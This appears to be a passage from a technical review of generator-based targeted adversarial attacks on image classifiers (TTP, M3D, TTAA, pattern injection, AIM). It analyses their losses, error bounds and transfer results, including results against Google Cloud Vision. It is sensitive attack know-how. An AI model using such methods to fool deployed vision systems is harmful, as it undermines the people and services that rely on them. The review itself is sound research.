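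This supports a narrower claim than TTP needs, namely that models agree about typical members of a class. A per-image experiment on CIFAR-10 by Gao and colleagues also suggests this. They compared cross-entropy with two ways of matching real outputs. One minimised the squared distance to the surrogate's output for a random target-class image. The other used the mean output for "easy" images, for which the surrogate had a low loss and a small gradient. Over three attacks and six pairs of models, the average success rates were 14.6% for cross-entropy, 13.5% for random images and 14.9% for easy ones. Cross-entropy beat random matching in all 18 comparisons, and easy images beat cross-entropy in all 18, but always by less than one percentage point.

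TTP also pairs its perturbed images with random target-class images, so these results are evidence against the idea that this kind of matching is better in itself. The comparison with TTP is loose, because TTP uses a different loss and trains a generator, which averages over many pairs. The small advantage of easy images may also have little to do with density. The surrogate gives them a high target probability, so matching them is similar to using a hard label.

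TTP's results with several surrogates raise a further doubt. Naseer and colleagues trained one set of generators against VGG19 and another against four VGG networks of different depths. With all four surrogates, the average success rate on four victims from other families rose from 37.9% to 60.5%. If VGG19's outputs described the target class in a way that other models shared, adding three surrogates from the same family should not have helped so much.

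### Two surrogates that learn to disagree

M3D builds the variation between models into training. Zhao and colleagues use two surrogates with the same architecture and keep training both of them alongside the generator. The method combines three losses, each averaged over a batch:

- The attack loss, Lᵃ, is the cross-entropy of both surrogates' outputs for the perturbed images, with the target class as the label.
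- The disagreement loss, Lᵈ, is the sum of the absolute differences between the two surrogates' outputs for the same perturbed image.
- The classification loss, Lᶜ, is the cross-entropy of both surrogates' outputs for the clean images, with their true labels.

Suppose the surrogates give a perturbed goose image probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for fire truck, goose and cannon in one case, and 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 in the other. The attack loss is 0.11 + 0.51 = 0.62. The disagreement loss, if computed on probabilities, is 0.30 + 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.60.

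Each training step has two updates:

1. The generator perturbs a batch of images, and the attacker updates it to lower Lᵃ + Lᵈ while both surrogates stay fixed.
2. The attacker passes the clean images through the surrogates and updates them to lower Lᶜ − Lᵈ while the generator stays fixed.

The generator thus learns to make the surrogates all predict the target class, while the surrogates learn to make different predictions on the perturbed images. Without the classification loss, the surrogates could differ by making arbitrary predictions. This loss requires a true label for every source image, which TTP does not need, but M3D needs no separate collection of target-class images.

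The surrogates must also start out slightly different, because identical surrogates would receive identical updates and never disagree. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary for Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, start one from a pretrained network and the other from a copy fine-tuned for a few steps. In their published code, a single batch of fine-tuning is enough.

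The classification loss may explain why this improves transfer. One surrogate can create disagreement by learning to ignore a pattern that the generator adds. It can easily ignore a pattern that doesn't help it recognise real fire trucks, but if it ignored ladders or red panels, it would misclassify photographs of the trucks. Over many updates, the generator would have to rely on patterns that an accurate classifier needs. Zhao and colleagues describe the effect geometrically, as moving perturbed images closer to the target class.

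### The error bound and its assumptions

Zhao and colleagues derive M3D from an upper bound on the victim's error:

E(victim, target) ≤ E(surrogate, target) + max E(h, h′) + Ω.

Here E is the average difference between two sets of answers on perturbed images. The first two terms compare a model's answers with the target label. The maximum is taken over every pair of classifiers h and h′ in H, the set of all classifiers that perform well on the task. Ω accounts for the difference between the training images and new ones.

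The main step is simplest when E counts differing labels. Whenever the victim misses the target, either the surrogate misses it too or the two models disagree. If the surrogate misses on 3% of images and the models disagree on 25%, the victim can miss on at most 28%. The attacker can't measure disagreement with an unseen victim, so the bound uses the largest disagreement between any two members of H instead.

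The bound only helps if the victim belongs to H and the largest disagreement between models in H is small. A broad H plausibly includes the victim, but it also includes models that disagree widely. Naseer and colleagues tested a ResNet50 trained on adversarially perturbed images, with changes of up to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. It classified 72.05% of ordinary photographs correctly, slightly more than an ordinary VGG16 at 71.59%, so there is no obvious reason to include the VGG16 in H but exclude this ResNet50. An ordinary ResNet50 assigned 98.33% of M3D's perturbed images to the target class, while the adversarially trained one assigned only 0.85%. The two ResNet50s therefore disagreed on at least 97% of the images, and if H includes both, the bound guarantees almost nothing.

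The bound would be more useful if H included only ordinarily trained classifiers, but even then M3D would not find the pair that disagrees most. It searches only pairs of networks that share an architecture and start from nearly the same weights, and it updates them only once per batch, so the disagreement it finds can be much smaller than the true maximum. With VGG19 as the surrogate architecture, an ordinary VGG19 classified 99.22% of M3D's images as the target class, while ResNet152 did so for 68.41%, so these two models disagreed on at least 30% of the images.

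The bound also requires E to obey the triangle inequality, which means that the difference between two outputs can't exceed the sum of their differences from a third. Cross-entropy, which M3D uses as its attack loss, violates this. Suppose there are two classes, and the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.5 while the victim gives it 0.01. The victim's cross-entropy for the target is 4.61. The surrogate's is 0.69, and the cross-entropy of the victim's output against the surrogate's is 2.31. These two add up to 3.00, which is less than 4.61.

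This flaw is easy to repair by measuring the difference between two probability vectors as half the sum of their absolute differences, which obeys the triangle inequality and always lies between 0 and 1, as the proof requires. A model's difference from the target label is then 1 − pₜ, where pₜ is the probability the model gives the target class. Since 1 − pₜ is never greater than −ln pₜ, lowering the surrogate's cross-entropy also lowers an upper limit on this difference. M3D's use of cross-entropy is therefore compatible with the corrected bound.

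Ω is harder to dismiss, although Zhao and colleagues call it minor. One part depends on the number of training images and is only about 0.012 with 49,950 images and δ = 0.05. The rest consists of two terms that depend on how well classifiers in H could fit random labels. Large networks can do this very well, and in the worst case each term reaches 1, the highest possible error. The proof also treats the perturbed training images as a fresh sample, although the generator has learned from them. The bound is a reasonable motivation for training against disagreement, but it doesn't guarantee that the perturbations will transfer.

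### M3D's results

The experiments support M3D much more strongly than the bound does. Zhao and colleagues used the same ten targets, test photographs and budget of 16 as the TTP paper. The table also includes TTP generators trained against four networks from the surrogate's family.

| Surrogate or family | Victim | TTP, one surrogate | TTP, four surrogates | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | DenseNet121 | 45.77% | 71.41% | 79.46% |
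| VGG19 | ResNet50 | 45.87% | 71.68% | 81.91% |
| VGG19 | ResNet152 | 27.18% | 50.78% | 68.41% |
| VGG19 | WideResNet-50-2 | 32.63% | 48.03% | 68.43% |
| DenseNet121 | VGG19 | 58.90% | 76.96% | 92.73% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | 68.72% | 88.81% | 94.23% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | 57.11% | 83.48% | 90.06% |
| DenseNet121 | WideResNet-50-2 | 56.80% | 81.85% | 90.75% |
| ResNet50 | VGG19 | 78.15% | 90.43% | 92.41% |
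| ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | 81.64% | 94.39% | 94.39% |
| ResNet50 | WideResNet-50-2 | 78.25% | 92.63% | 93.87% |

M3D's average lead over single-surrogate TTP is largest for VGG19, at 37 points across four victim models. The four-network TTP generators closed most of the gap for the ResNets, but only about 60% of it for the VGGs. Using different fixed surrogates evidently helps, and using two trained surrogates with the same architecture can help more. M3D is also ahead in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who credit its two surrogates with reducing overfitting to a single model.

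Zhao and colleagues also counted how often models assigned a perturbed image to any class other than its original one. M3D and TTP did about equally well on this measure, so nearly all of M3D's advantage is in reaching the target class. This matches the anemone fish example, where models share the boundary around the true class but differ in which classes lie beyond it.

When shown only the perturbations made against VGG19, VGG19 itself assigned 75.11% of TTP's and 78.78% of M3D's to the target class. DenseNet121's share tripled from 9.36% with TTP to 28.18% with M3D, and ResNet50's rose from 10.58% to 17.62%. M3D's generators had learned patterns that more models associate with the target, even though their only description of it was a class label.

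Some of M3D's advantage over TTP extends to a commercial system whose labels and training data the attackers did not know. Zhao and colleagues submitted images perturbed against ResNet50 to Google Cloud Vision and counted a success if the target or a similar class appeared among its ten most likely labels. Over five target classes, M3D averaged 38% and TTP 12%. The criterion was lenient, since any dog label counted for "bulldog", and they do not report how often the unperturbed photographs would have met it.

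### What the ablation separates

M3D's ablation is especially relevant to the boundary argument because all three versions specify the target with cross-entropy. The first is the cross-entropy baseline described earlier, trained against one fixed ResNet50. The second uses two trainable ResNet50s without a disagreement loss, and the third is the complete method. The table combines these results with those of the earlier generators. The ordinary victims are VGG19, DenseNet121, ResNet152 and WideResNet-50-2.

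| Generator | Average over four ordinary victims | ResNet50 trained on stylised images |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 64.2% | 12.96% |
| CDA | 69.4% | 9.21% |
| Cross-entropy, one fixed surrogate | 77.6% | 24.18% |
| TTP | 79.7% | 30.17% |
| Cross-entropy, two trainable surrogates | 80.4% | 31.48% |
| Complete M3D | 93.6% | 65.36% |

Reliance on class boundaries does not seem to be the main obstacle, because the generator with cross-entropy and one fixed surrogate came within about two points of TTP on the ordinary victims instead of staying close to GAP. The second surrogate added about three points, and the disagreement loss another 13. On the stylised ResNet50, the disagreement loss more than doubled the success rate.

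These figures suggest that targeted transfer suffers because the generator fits one fixed surrogate too closely, not because it uses class information. Class boundaries may still contribute, since a generator can overfit to the position of one model's boundaries. M3D reduces that risk by varying the models, without replacing the class label with real target-class images.

The comparison with TTP and GAP is not a controlled test. Zhao and colleagues took the TTP and GAP figures from the TTP paper, where Naseer and colleagues had run GAP with its original settings, so GAP lacked the blur that both TTP and the M3D ablation used. M3D's learning rate was also twice TTP's, and the published M3D generators trained for 10 epochs instead of 20.

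Data augmentation is another possible difference. The M3D supplement says the method uses the same random alterations as TTP, but not whether the simpler versions in the ablation also used them. If they did, that would help explain why the cross-entropy baseline nearly matched TTP. The baseline's lead over GAP might then come largely from the blur and the altered images.

Within the ablation, the step from two trainable surrogates to the complete method trains the surrogates to disagree and also trains the generator to make them agree. Using the disagreement loss only for the surrogates would show whether the generator needs it too. Training a single surrogate to resist the perturbations would show whether two are necessary.

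A controlled test of the boundary argument would pair each of two losses with each of three sets of surrogates. The losses would be cross-entropy with a hard label and TTP's complete loss. The surrogates would be one fixed network, two fixed networks, and two networks that learn to disagree while staying accurate on labelled images. All six combinations would use the same generator, blur, source images, altered copies and number of updates, but the learning rate would be tuned separately for each loss. The experimenter would repeat each combination from several random starting weights and test it on the same victims.

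If Naseer and colleagues are right, TTP's loss should have a clear advantage with one fixed surrogate and probably keep some of that advantage with the other surrogate arrangements. If overfitting to one surrogate is the main obstacle, the two losses should perform similarly within each arrangement, and both should improve greatly when the surrogates are trained to make different predictions. Combining TTP's loss with M3D's surrogates would be particularly informative, because neither team tested it. If the combination outperformed M3D, matching real target-class images would still help.

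## Learned discriminators, target patterns and guiding images

M3D changes the surrogates and keeps the class label. Three other successors to TTP keep a fixed surrogate and real target-class images but use the images differently. TTAA trains a discriminator on the images, pattern injection stores a summary of them in the generator, and AIM gives the generator one target-class image alongside each source image. All three still need a separate generator for each target class.

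### TTAA: a discriminator for intermediate features

Wang, Yang and colleagues presented TTAA in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023). They argue that neither a classifier's outputs nor its intermediate features are enough alone. They say an attack on the outputs transfers poorly because it leaves much of the original class in the image, while intermediate features are more alike across models but not sensitive enough to the target label.

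TTAA therefore uses two losses. One is TTP's two-way KL divergence, unchanged. The other comes from a discriminator, a network with four convolutional layers. It receives a feature map from an intermediate layer of the surrogate and estimates the probability that the map comes from a real target-class image. If r is the feature map of a real image, r′ that of a perturbed one and D the discriminator's estimate, training minimises

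- −ln D(r) − ln(1 − D(r′)) for the discriminator, and
- −ln D(r′) for the generator.

If the discriminator gives a real owl 0.9 and a perturbed goose 0.2, its loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33 and the generator's is 1.61. The generator changes its perturbations to raise the 0.2, and the discriminator then learns to detect other differences. The surrogate stays frozen.

*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* describes TTAA as a combination of TTP and FDA. FDA's small per-layer classifiers are fixed before the attack starts, so a perturbation can exploit their weaknesses, whereas TTAA's discriminator keeps learning and can correct such weaknesses.

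The discriminator also comes closer to comparing two distributions than TTP's distribution loss does. If a feature map is three times as common among real images as among perturbed ones, the discriminator's loss is lowest when it outputs 3/4 for that map. The discriminator could easily detect a generator that produced the same features for every photograph, because real target-class images vary. The feature loss can therefore discourage the collapse to a central output that the distribution loss encourages. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not measure whether their perturbed images are more varied than TTP's.

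TTAA also adds random perturbation dropping. During training, a random mask removes several squares from each perturbation before the surrogate receives the image. The generator then cannot concentrate its pattern in one region, since that region may be missing. After training, the attacker uses the whole perturbation.

### How much TTAA gains

TTAA's headline result is a 95.13% success rate from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121. Naseer and colleagues reported 45.77% for TTP on nearly the same pair, using a VGG-19 with batch normalisation. Both teams used a perturbation budget of 16, 50,000 source images and 1,300 target-class images per class. But TTAA's figure covers three target classes instead of ten and 10,000 test images instead of 49,950, and its generators trained for 60 epochs instead of 20.

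The three classes are great grey owl, goose and French bulldog. They do not seem unusually easy, since TTP averaged 68.2% on them and 78.8% on all ten classes in the earlier per-class results from ResNet50 to VGG16.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also ran TTP in their own tests, which allows a closer comparison. For each surrogate, the table shows the success rate averaged over six victim models.

| Surrogate | TTP, photographs | TTAA, photographs | TTP, paintings | TTAA, paintings |
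|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 36.9% | 76.0% | 36.7% | 42.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 82.1% | 58.1% | 68.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.4% | 70.7% | 52.7% | 61.5% |

With ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, TTAA leads by 9 to 14 points on both photographs and paintings. With VGG-19, it leads by 39 points on photographs but only 6 on paintings. On the headline pair, its success rate falls from 95.13% to 39.12%, slightly below TTP's 42.54%.

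The TTP paper used paintings only for training, but the TTAA tests seem to perturb paintings too, while the target-class images are still ImageNet photographs. This may make the discriminator less useful, because it can distinguish a perturbed painting from a photograph of an owl by the brushwork. The generator cannot remove brushwork within a budget of 16, so part of the feature loss would push it towards a change it cannot make. That would not explain why the drop is so much larger with VGG-19 than with the other surrogates.

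PGD combined with DRA, a technique that takes the distribution of the data into account, was a stronger competitor than TTP on the headline pair, reaching 87.70%. The combination beat TTAA on 4 of the 18 surrogate-victim pairs, including the two with SqueezeNet as the victim and VGG-19 or DenseNet-121 as the surrogate.

The ablation covers three pairs of models. Success was lowest with the label loss alone, rose clearly with the discriminator and rose again with random dropping. The ablation did not test the feature loss alone. The chart's scale ends at 80%, so it cannot include the 95.13% result, and the ablation probably used paintings. Wang, Yang and colleagues also chose each surrogate's feature layer after measuring how well different layers transferred to the victim models. An attacker without access to the victims would have to choose the layer using other models, which might give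 worse results.

Later work supports the idea of dropping parts of the perturbation. Fang and colleagues adopted it when fine-tuning their text-guided generator on single classes, because ordinary fine-tuning had overfitted on some of them. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, tested it separately in TGAF, a generator for several classes. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, masking two blocks of a 3×3 grid raised the average success rate on six convolutional victims from 60.0% to 64.3%. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TGAF's form of mask did 9 points better than Fang and colleagues' version.

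### Pattern injection: a stored summary of the class

Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks with Pattern Injection*, kept TTP's three losses and redesigned the generator. They begin with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. An image x has two independent causes, its content and its style, and only the content is relevant to the true class. They then write the classifier's prediction y as a sum over possible styles s:

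P(y|x) = Σₛ P(s|x) P(y|x, s).

They take the last factor as a sign that classifiers learn links between style and label, and conclude that an attacker should add the target class's style or pattern to the image.

The equation does not support this conclusion, because it holds for any variable s. A classifier receives only the image, so once x is fixed, knowing s cannot change its prediction. P(y|x, s) then equals P(y|x), and the formula reduces to P(y|x) = P(y|x). The graph's assumptions also weaken the argument. If style is independent of content and only content determines the class, then style is unrelated to the class, and a classifier gains little from learning it. In real photographs, style and class are related, as with snowmobiles and pine trees. It is still plausible that classifiers use texture and style, but the evidence comes from experiments like those of Ilyas and colleagues,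 not from the graph.

The new generator has two special components. One makes its convolutions depend on the image. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over a feature map. TTP's generator applies the same kernels W to every image, whereas this generator uses W + ΔW. The second part is a weighted sum of several learned kernels,

ΔW = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + … + α_N W_N,

and an attention mechanism computes the weights α from the features of the current image. A goose and a parachute can therefore receive different mixtures of the same kernels.

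The other component injects the target pattern. For each channel of a feature map X, it subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation σ, and applies a scale γ and a shift β obtained from target-class images:

AdaCN(X) = γ (X − μ)/σ + β.

For example, in a channel with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 14 first becomes (14 − 10) / 2 = 2. With γ = 3 and β = 5, it then becomes 3 × 2 + 5 = 11. Training keeps a running average of γ and β over many batches, which serves as the prototype of the class. The trained generator uses this prototype for every image, so the attacker no longer needs the target-class images.

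For a generator with only one target class, the finished prototype is a fixed list of numbers, so the generator could learn equivalent scales and shifts as ordinary weights. The prototype may still make training easier, but it does not add to what the generator can store about the class.

### What the theory of pattern injection establishes

Feng and colleagues also offer a theoretical analysis, which they say guarantees the method's effectiveness. It considers two classes whose members follow normal distributions, with means μₛ for the source and μₜ for the target, and a classifier that knows both distributions. The aim is to find the perturbation of limited length that raises the target score most. If both classes have the same spread, with variances in a diagonal matrix Σ, the answer is

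δ = c Σ⁻¹(μₜ − μₛ),

where c is a positive number set by the budget. Suppose images have two features, the target mean is higher by 4 in both, and the variances are 1 and 4. The best perturbation points in the direction (4, 1), so it mostly changes the feature that separates the classes more reliably.

In the full proof by Feng and colleagues, the best perturbation is the same for every source image, although the solution is written with the source image xₛ in it. The bracketed term in their formula is A⁻¹(A(xₛ − μₛ) + μₜ) − xₛ, where A adjusts for differences in spread. This simplifies to A⁻¹μₜ − μₛ, which does not contain xₛ. The analysis therefore supports adding a fixed target pattern but does not justify kernels that adapt to the image.

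Other assumptions limit the analysis further. When the spreads differ, the proof rescales an image according to its true class, which a classifier would not know. The budget limits the perturbation's overall length instead of the largest change to a pixel. Most importantly, the attacker knows the classifier and there is no second model, so the analysis cannot guarantee transfer.

### Results for pattern injection

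The new generator is trained with TTP's losses, so the experiments mainly compare the two generator designs. The main test used eight target classes, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16. With ResNet-152 as the source model, the new generator averaged 65.4% over six victim models, compared with 60.1% for TTP. With VGG-16 as the source model, the averages were 25.8% and 22.5%.

The largest gain over TTP was with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, at 52.8% to TTP's 31.1%, but part of it may come from a weak baseline, since Yang and colleagues had reported 46.0% for TTP with the same surrogate and number of classes. Feng and colleagues found an average gain of only 2.02 points in a test on the TTP paper's ten classes and 49,950 photographs, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and three victim models.

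They also tested Google Cloud Vision. With ResNet-152 as the source model, their method succeeded on 37.5% of images, while four per-image attacks succeeded on 7.7% to 9.5%. The test did not include TTP. The success criterion was also generous: for the target class grey owl, "bird" or "beak" among the top ten labels counted as a success.

The ablations vary the number of kernels and of target-class images. Success levelled off at four kernels per module but kept rising up to 1,000 target-class images, which suggests that a large collection helps more than one would expect from TTP's averaged losses alone. However, the chart's scale runs only from 55% to 70%, so even 50 images seem to have produced most of the effect. Because no run removes the prototype or the image-specific kernels, the source of the gains remains unclear.

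### AIM: one example at a time

*AIM* (Li, Ma and Jiang, 2025) gives the generator a second input, a randomly chosen image of the target class. A module turns this guiding image into scales and shifts for the generator's feature maps. This resembles pattern injection, but the scales and shifts come from a single image and change with it. The attacker needs a guiding image each time they use the generator, though it can differ from those used in training.

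AIM's generator receives the target-class image that its output will be compared with, so it can learn to reproduce that image's particular features, whereas TTP's generator can only learn to match average features.

AIM's contrastive logit loss compares the surrogate's logits for the perturbed image (z′), the guiding image (z₉) and the clean image (z):

½‖z′ − z₉‖² + ½ max(0, m − ‖z′ − z‖)².

One term pulls the perturbed image's logits towards those of the guiding image. The other pushes them away from the clean image's logits, but only while the two are less than the margin m = 0.2 apart. If the clean logits are 2, 1 and 0, changing one of them by 0.2 makes this term zero. With 1,000 logits, it probably stops having an effect almost as soon as training begins. That leaves the squared distance between the perturbed and guiding images' logits, which, unlike TTP's softmax, is also affected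 by raising all logits equally.

The mid-layer similarity loss uses the features h from an intermediate layer of the surrogate:

cos(h′, h) − cos(h′, h₉).

Suppose the perturbed image has a similarity of 0.9 to the clean image and 0.3 to the guiding image, which gives a loss of 0.6. If training changes these to 0.4 and 0.7, the loss falls to −0.3. The generator minimises the sum of the two losses.

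Li and colleagues tested the same three animal classes as the TTAA paper, at a budget of 16. The table leaves out each surrogate's result on itself. The transformers, which process images as patches, are two versions of ViT and one of Swin.

| Surrogate | Victims | TTP | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Six convolutional networks | 51.8% | 75.7% |
| ResNet-152 | Three transformers | 5.8% | 21.0% |
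| DenseNet-169 | Six convolutional networks | 48.5% | 73.5% |
| DenseNet-169 | Three transformers | 5.9% | 24.4% |

Most of AIM's gain over TTP on convolutional networks comes from the VGGs and Inception-v3. In transfer from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, AIM reached 75.11% and TTP 29.87%, while on DenseNet-121 they were only two points apart. The low TTP figure on VGG-16 is hard to reconcile with the 62.82% that Feng and colleagues measured for the same two models, although they used other target classes. With their figure as the baseline, AIM's lead would be 12 points instead of 45. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, AIM scores lower than TTP on average.

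Li and colleagues describe their method, AIM, as the first to attack ViT successfully, but that depends on what counts as success. C-GSP, published three years earlier, reached 21% to 22% on a ViT when the TGAF team re-ran it, compared with AIM's 25% to 31% on the same size of model. The two tests used different surrogates and target classes.

AIM's ablation of the two losses used ResNet-152 and averaged results over all ten models, including ResNet-152 itself. The logit loss alone reached 16.51%, the similarity loss alone 42.08%, and both together 61.51%. The ablation has no targeted run with both losses but no guiding image as input, so it doesn't measure how much that input helps the generator. A guiding image is not enough by itself, since the run with only the logit loss had one and still scored below CDA, which averaged 39.34% without one.

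The choice of guiding image also affected the results. For great grey owl, random images averaged 57.16%, while two manual selections of typical owls gave 62.55% and 65.11%. Images with the highest or lowest CLIP scores gave about 51%, so CLIP's score did not identify a good guiding image.

### What represents the class

The four methods extract different information from the same kind of target-class images.

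| Method | Representation of the target class | Needed after training |
|---|---|---|
| TTP | Averages of the surrogate's outputs | Generator |
| TTAA | The same averages and a discriminator that keeps learning | Generator |
| Pattern injection | The same averages and a scale and shift per channel | Generator with its stored prototype |
| AIM | Logits and features of one example at a time | Generator and a guiding image |

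TTP's averages lose the variety within the class, and pattern injection only adds another average inside the generator. TTAA's discriminator can classify many different feature maps as typical of the class, so it is better suited to a varied class, but it can also rely on differences unrelated to the class, such as brushwork. AIM keeps the details of one example, including an unusual pose or background that other classifiers may not associate with the class.

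These representations can't be ranked from the results, because the papers also differ in generator, training and baselines. The results do show that an attack can succeed without target-class images. After masked fine-tuning on single classes, Fang and colleagues' text-guided generator averaged 70.0% success over six victim models when trained against Inception-v3, compared with 52.8% for pattern injection. With ResNet-152, the averages were 68.8% and 65.4%. TGAF represents the class with a picture-like grid of numbers from a text-to-image diffusion model and trains with cross-entropy alone.

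### Are labels or features alone insufficient?

The ablation in the TTAA paper tests only half of the paper's claim. Adding the discriminator to the label loss improved transfer, so the label loss alone left room for improvement in that setting. But Zhao and colleagues showed with M3D that a method can transfer well using only labels. Wang and colleagues repeat the TTAA claim as a lesson of their benchmark, although M3D performs best among the generators they compare.

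AIM provides the missing test of features alone. Its similarity loss by itself averaged 42.08%, about the same as TTP's 42.61% in the same set of experiments, so features did as well as TTP's label outputs, at least with that TTP baseline. Adding the much weaker logit loss raised AIM's average by 19 points.

Per-image attacks on features give more mixed results. In Naseer and colleagues' comparison, a multi-layer version of FDA, when transferred to ResNet50, reached 48.3% from DenseNet121 but only 5.4% from VGG19. A poor surrogate can evidently limit a feature attack as much as it limits a label attack.

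The argument that features are insensitive to the target label also applies less to TTAA than to untargeted feature attacks such as LTP. TTAA's discriminator learns what target-class features look like, so its loss depends on the chosen class. Training with the discriminator alone would show whether the generator needs the label loss. Adding the discriminator to M3D would test whether features still help when the surrogates are not fixed.

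## Transfer to unseen architectures

Most papers on single-target generators measure transfer with all or part of a test Naseer and colleagues designed in 2021. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses far fewer images but adds transformers, and TTP scores much lower on it.

### The 2021 protocol

Naseer and colleagues took their ten target classes from the earlier work on FDA. For each target, they used the 49,950 ImageNet validation photographs that don't show the target class. The perturbation budget was 16. The published figures are averages over the ten classes, so each covers almost 500,000 perturbed images.

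With that many images, the choice of photographs barely affects the average, but the choice of target classes still does. In the earlier per-class results from ResNet50 to VGG16, success ranged from 56.7% for grey owl to 94.9% for hippopotamus, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. An average over ten such classes therefore has a standard error of about 4 points as an estimate for ImageNet classes in general, and using more photographs would not reduce it.

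Naseer and colleagues also tested 100 target classes. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 100 groups of ten and drew one class at random from each. If success varies as much among these classes as it did among the original ten, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points.

### Strong and weak surrogates

TTP reached 81.64% when transferred from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, about 8 points more than CDA and 10 more than GAP. It reached only 32.63% from VGG19 to WideResNet-50-2, a ResNet with wider layers, but CDA reached 8.35% and GAP 7.78%. The fourfold improvement that Naseer and colleagues highlight comes from this second pair.

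The table shows the average success rate over four victims. These are VGG19, DenseNet121, ResNet50, ResNet152 and WideResNet-50-2, without the surrogate itself.

| Surrogate | Target classes | GAP | CDA | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 10 | 11.4% | 11.6% | 37.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 10 | 40.2% | 46.8% | 60.4% |
| ResNet50 | 10 | 64.2% | 69.4% | 79.7% |
| ResNet50 | 100 | 52.6% | 55.7% | 74.3% |

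With ten classes, TTP's lead over CDA is 26 points when the surrogate is VGG19, 14 when it is DenseNet121 and 10 when it is ResNet50, so TTP helps most with poor surrogates. A surrogate's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicts how useful it is to an attacker. VGG19 classified 74.24% of them correctly and DenseNet121 74.65%, yet TTP's average was more than 20 points higher with DenseNet121.

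All three methods did worse with 100 classes than with ten. TTP lost about 5 points, which the choice of classes could explain, while GAP lost 12 and CDA 14. TTP's lead over CDA therefore grew from 10 points to 19, so results on the usual ten classes seem to understate TTP's advantage over the older generators. It is unknown whether the cross-entropy baseline from the M3D paper, which nearly matched TTP on ten classes, would also do so on 100.

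The rates still vary widely by target class. When Naseer and colleagues transferred perturbations from ResNet50 to DenseNet121 for six other targets, the rates ranged from 49.59% for rapeseed to 95.20% for lipstick.

A larger budget raises success only slightly on these victims. Naseer and colleagues compared budgets of 16 and 32 in the smaller test with 450 photographs per target, using ResNet50 as the surrogate. Doubling the budget raised TTP's success from 79.0% to 81.4% on VGG19, from 84.4% to 87.0% on DenseNet121 and from 81.9% to 86.6% on ResNet152. Most of the images that fail at 16 seem to need a different pattern rather than a stronger one.

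### Model disparity

Naseer and colleagues found that, within a family of models, targeted attacks succeed less often as the surrogate and victim differ more in size. Perturbations made against ResNet18 transfer poorly to the much deeper ResNet152. Those made against ResNet152 transfer better to ResNet50 than to ResNet18, although ResNet18 is the weaker classifier. Naseer and colleagues see this as a basic difference between targeted and untargeted transfer, and attribute it to the disparity between surrogate and victim.

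The difference makes sense because an untargeted attack benefits from any mistake, and a weak classifier makes more of them, while a targeted attack needs the victim to recognise a particular class in the perturbation. This suggests another explanation for the result on ResNet18, since a weak classifier may also recognise fewer real fire trucks. ResNet18 also has a simpler type of residual block than ResNet50 and ResNet152, so depth is not the only architectural difference.

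Naseer and colleagues point to skip connections, which carry a layer's input past later layers, as an explanation for differences in transfer across architecture families. ResNets and DenseNets have these connections, but VGGs do not. With DenseNet121 as the source model, TTP reached 68.72% on ResNet50 and 58.90% on VGG19, which is consistent with this explanation. With ResNet50 as the source, however, its results on DenseNet121 and VGG19 differed by only 3.5 points.

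Disparity cannot be the whole explanation, because the difference between two architectures is the same in both directions and the success rates are not.

| Pair | From the first to the second | From the second to the first |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 and VGG19 | 78.15% | 45.87% |
| ResNet50 and DenseNet121 | 81.64% | 68.72% |
| DenseNet121 and VGG19 | 58.90% | 45.77% |

ResNet50 is the better surrogate in both pairs that include it, and VGG19 is the worse one in both of its pairs. Generators evidently learn more transferable patterns from some networks than from others, whatever the victim. WideResNet-50-2 has the same depth and layout as ResNet50, but TTP transferred from ResNet50 to it slightly less well (78.25%) than to DenseNet121.

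Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over a batch of images, also affects transfer. Naseer and colleagues used ResNet and DenseNet surrogates to attack VGGs with and without it, and TTP did better on the versions that had it. They conclude that batch normalisation makes a model more vulnerable to targeted attacks. But ResNets and DenseNets also use it, so the result could instead reflect the greater similarity between these VGGs and the surrogates. A surrogate without batch normalisation would separate the two explanations. If similarity is the cause, perturbations trained against that surrogate should transfer better to the VGGs without batch normalisation.

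### Several surrogates from one family

An attacker can reduce the effect of disparity by training against several related networks, as the four-network generators from the comparison with M3D show. On ResNet152, for example, success rose from 27.18% with VGG19 alone to 50.78% with four VGGs of different depths. With the four ResNets, it reached 95.48%, but this is not a transfer result because ResNet152 was one of the surrogates.

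These generators did slightly worse on the original surrogate, with the rate falling from 98.54% to 97.34% for VGG19 and from 97.61% to 96.25% for DenseNet121. This would be expected if a generator trained against a single network partly learns patterns that work only on that network.

The benefit of an ensemble varies between target classes. On VGG16, replacing ResNet50 with the four ResNets raised the average from 78.8% to 89.1%. Grey owl, which augmentation had hardly helped, rose from 56.7% to 85.1%. Bulldog fell from 63.7% to 63.3%, so the paper's statement that ensembles help every target is not quite right.

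Choosing a better surrogate can improve transfer more than adding models from the same family as a poor one. On WideResNet-50-2, the four VGGs together reached 48.03%, while DenseNet121 alone reached 56.80% and ResNet50 alone 78.25%. DenseNet121 and ResNet50 have the advantage of using skip connections, as the victim does. Naseer and colleagues did not train a generator against a mixture of families, which would probably be the natural choice for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim.

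### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues use 1,000 images from a standard test collection, reduced from 299 to 224 pixels on each side. The perturbation budget is again 16, and ResNet-50 is the surrogate unless they state otherwise. The undefended victims are ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks and four transformers: ViT, PiT, Swin and Visformer, which combines convolution with attention.

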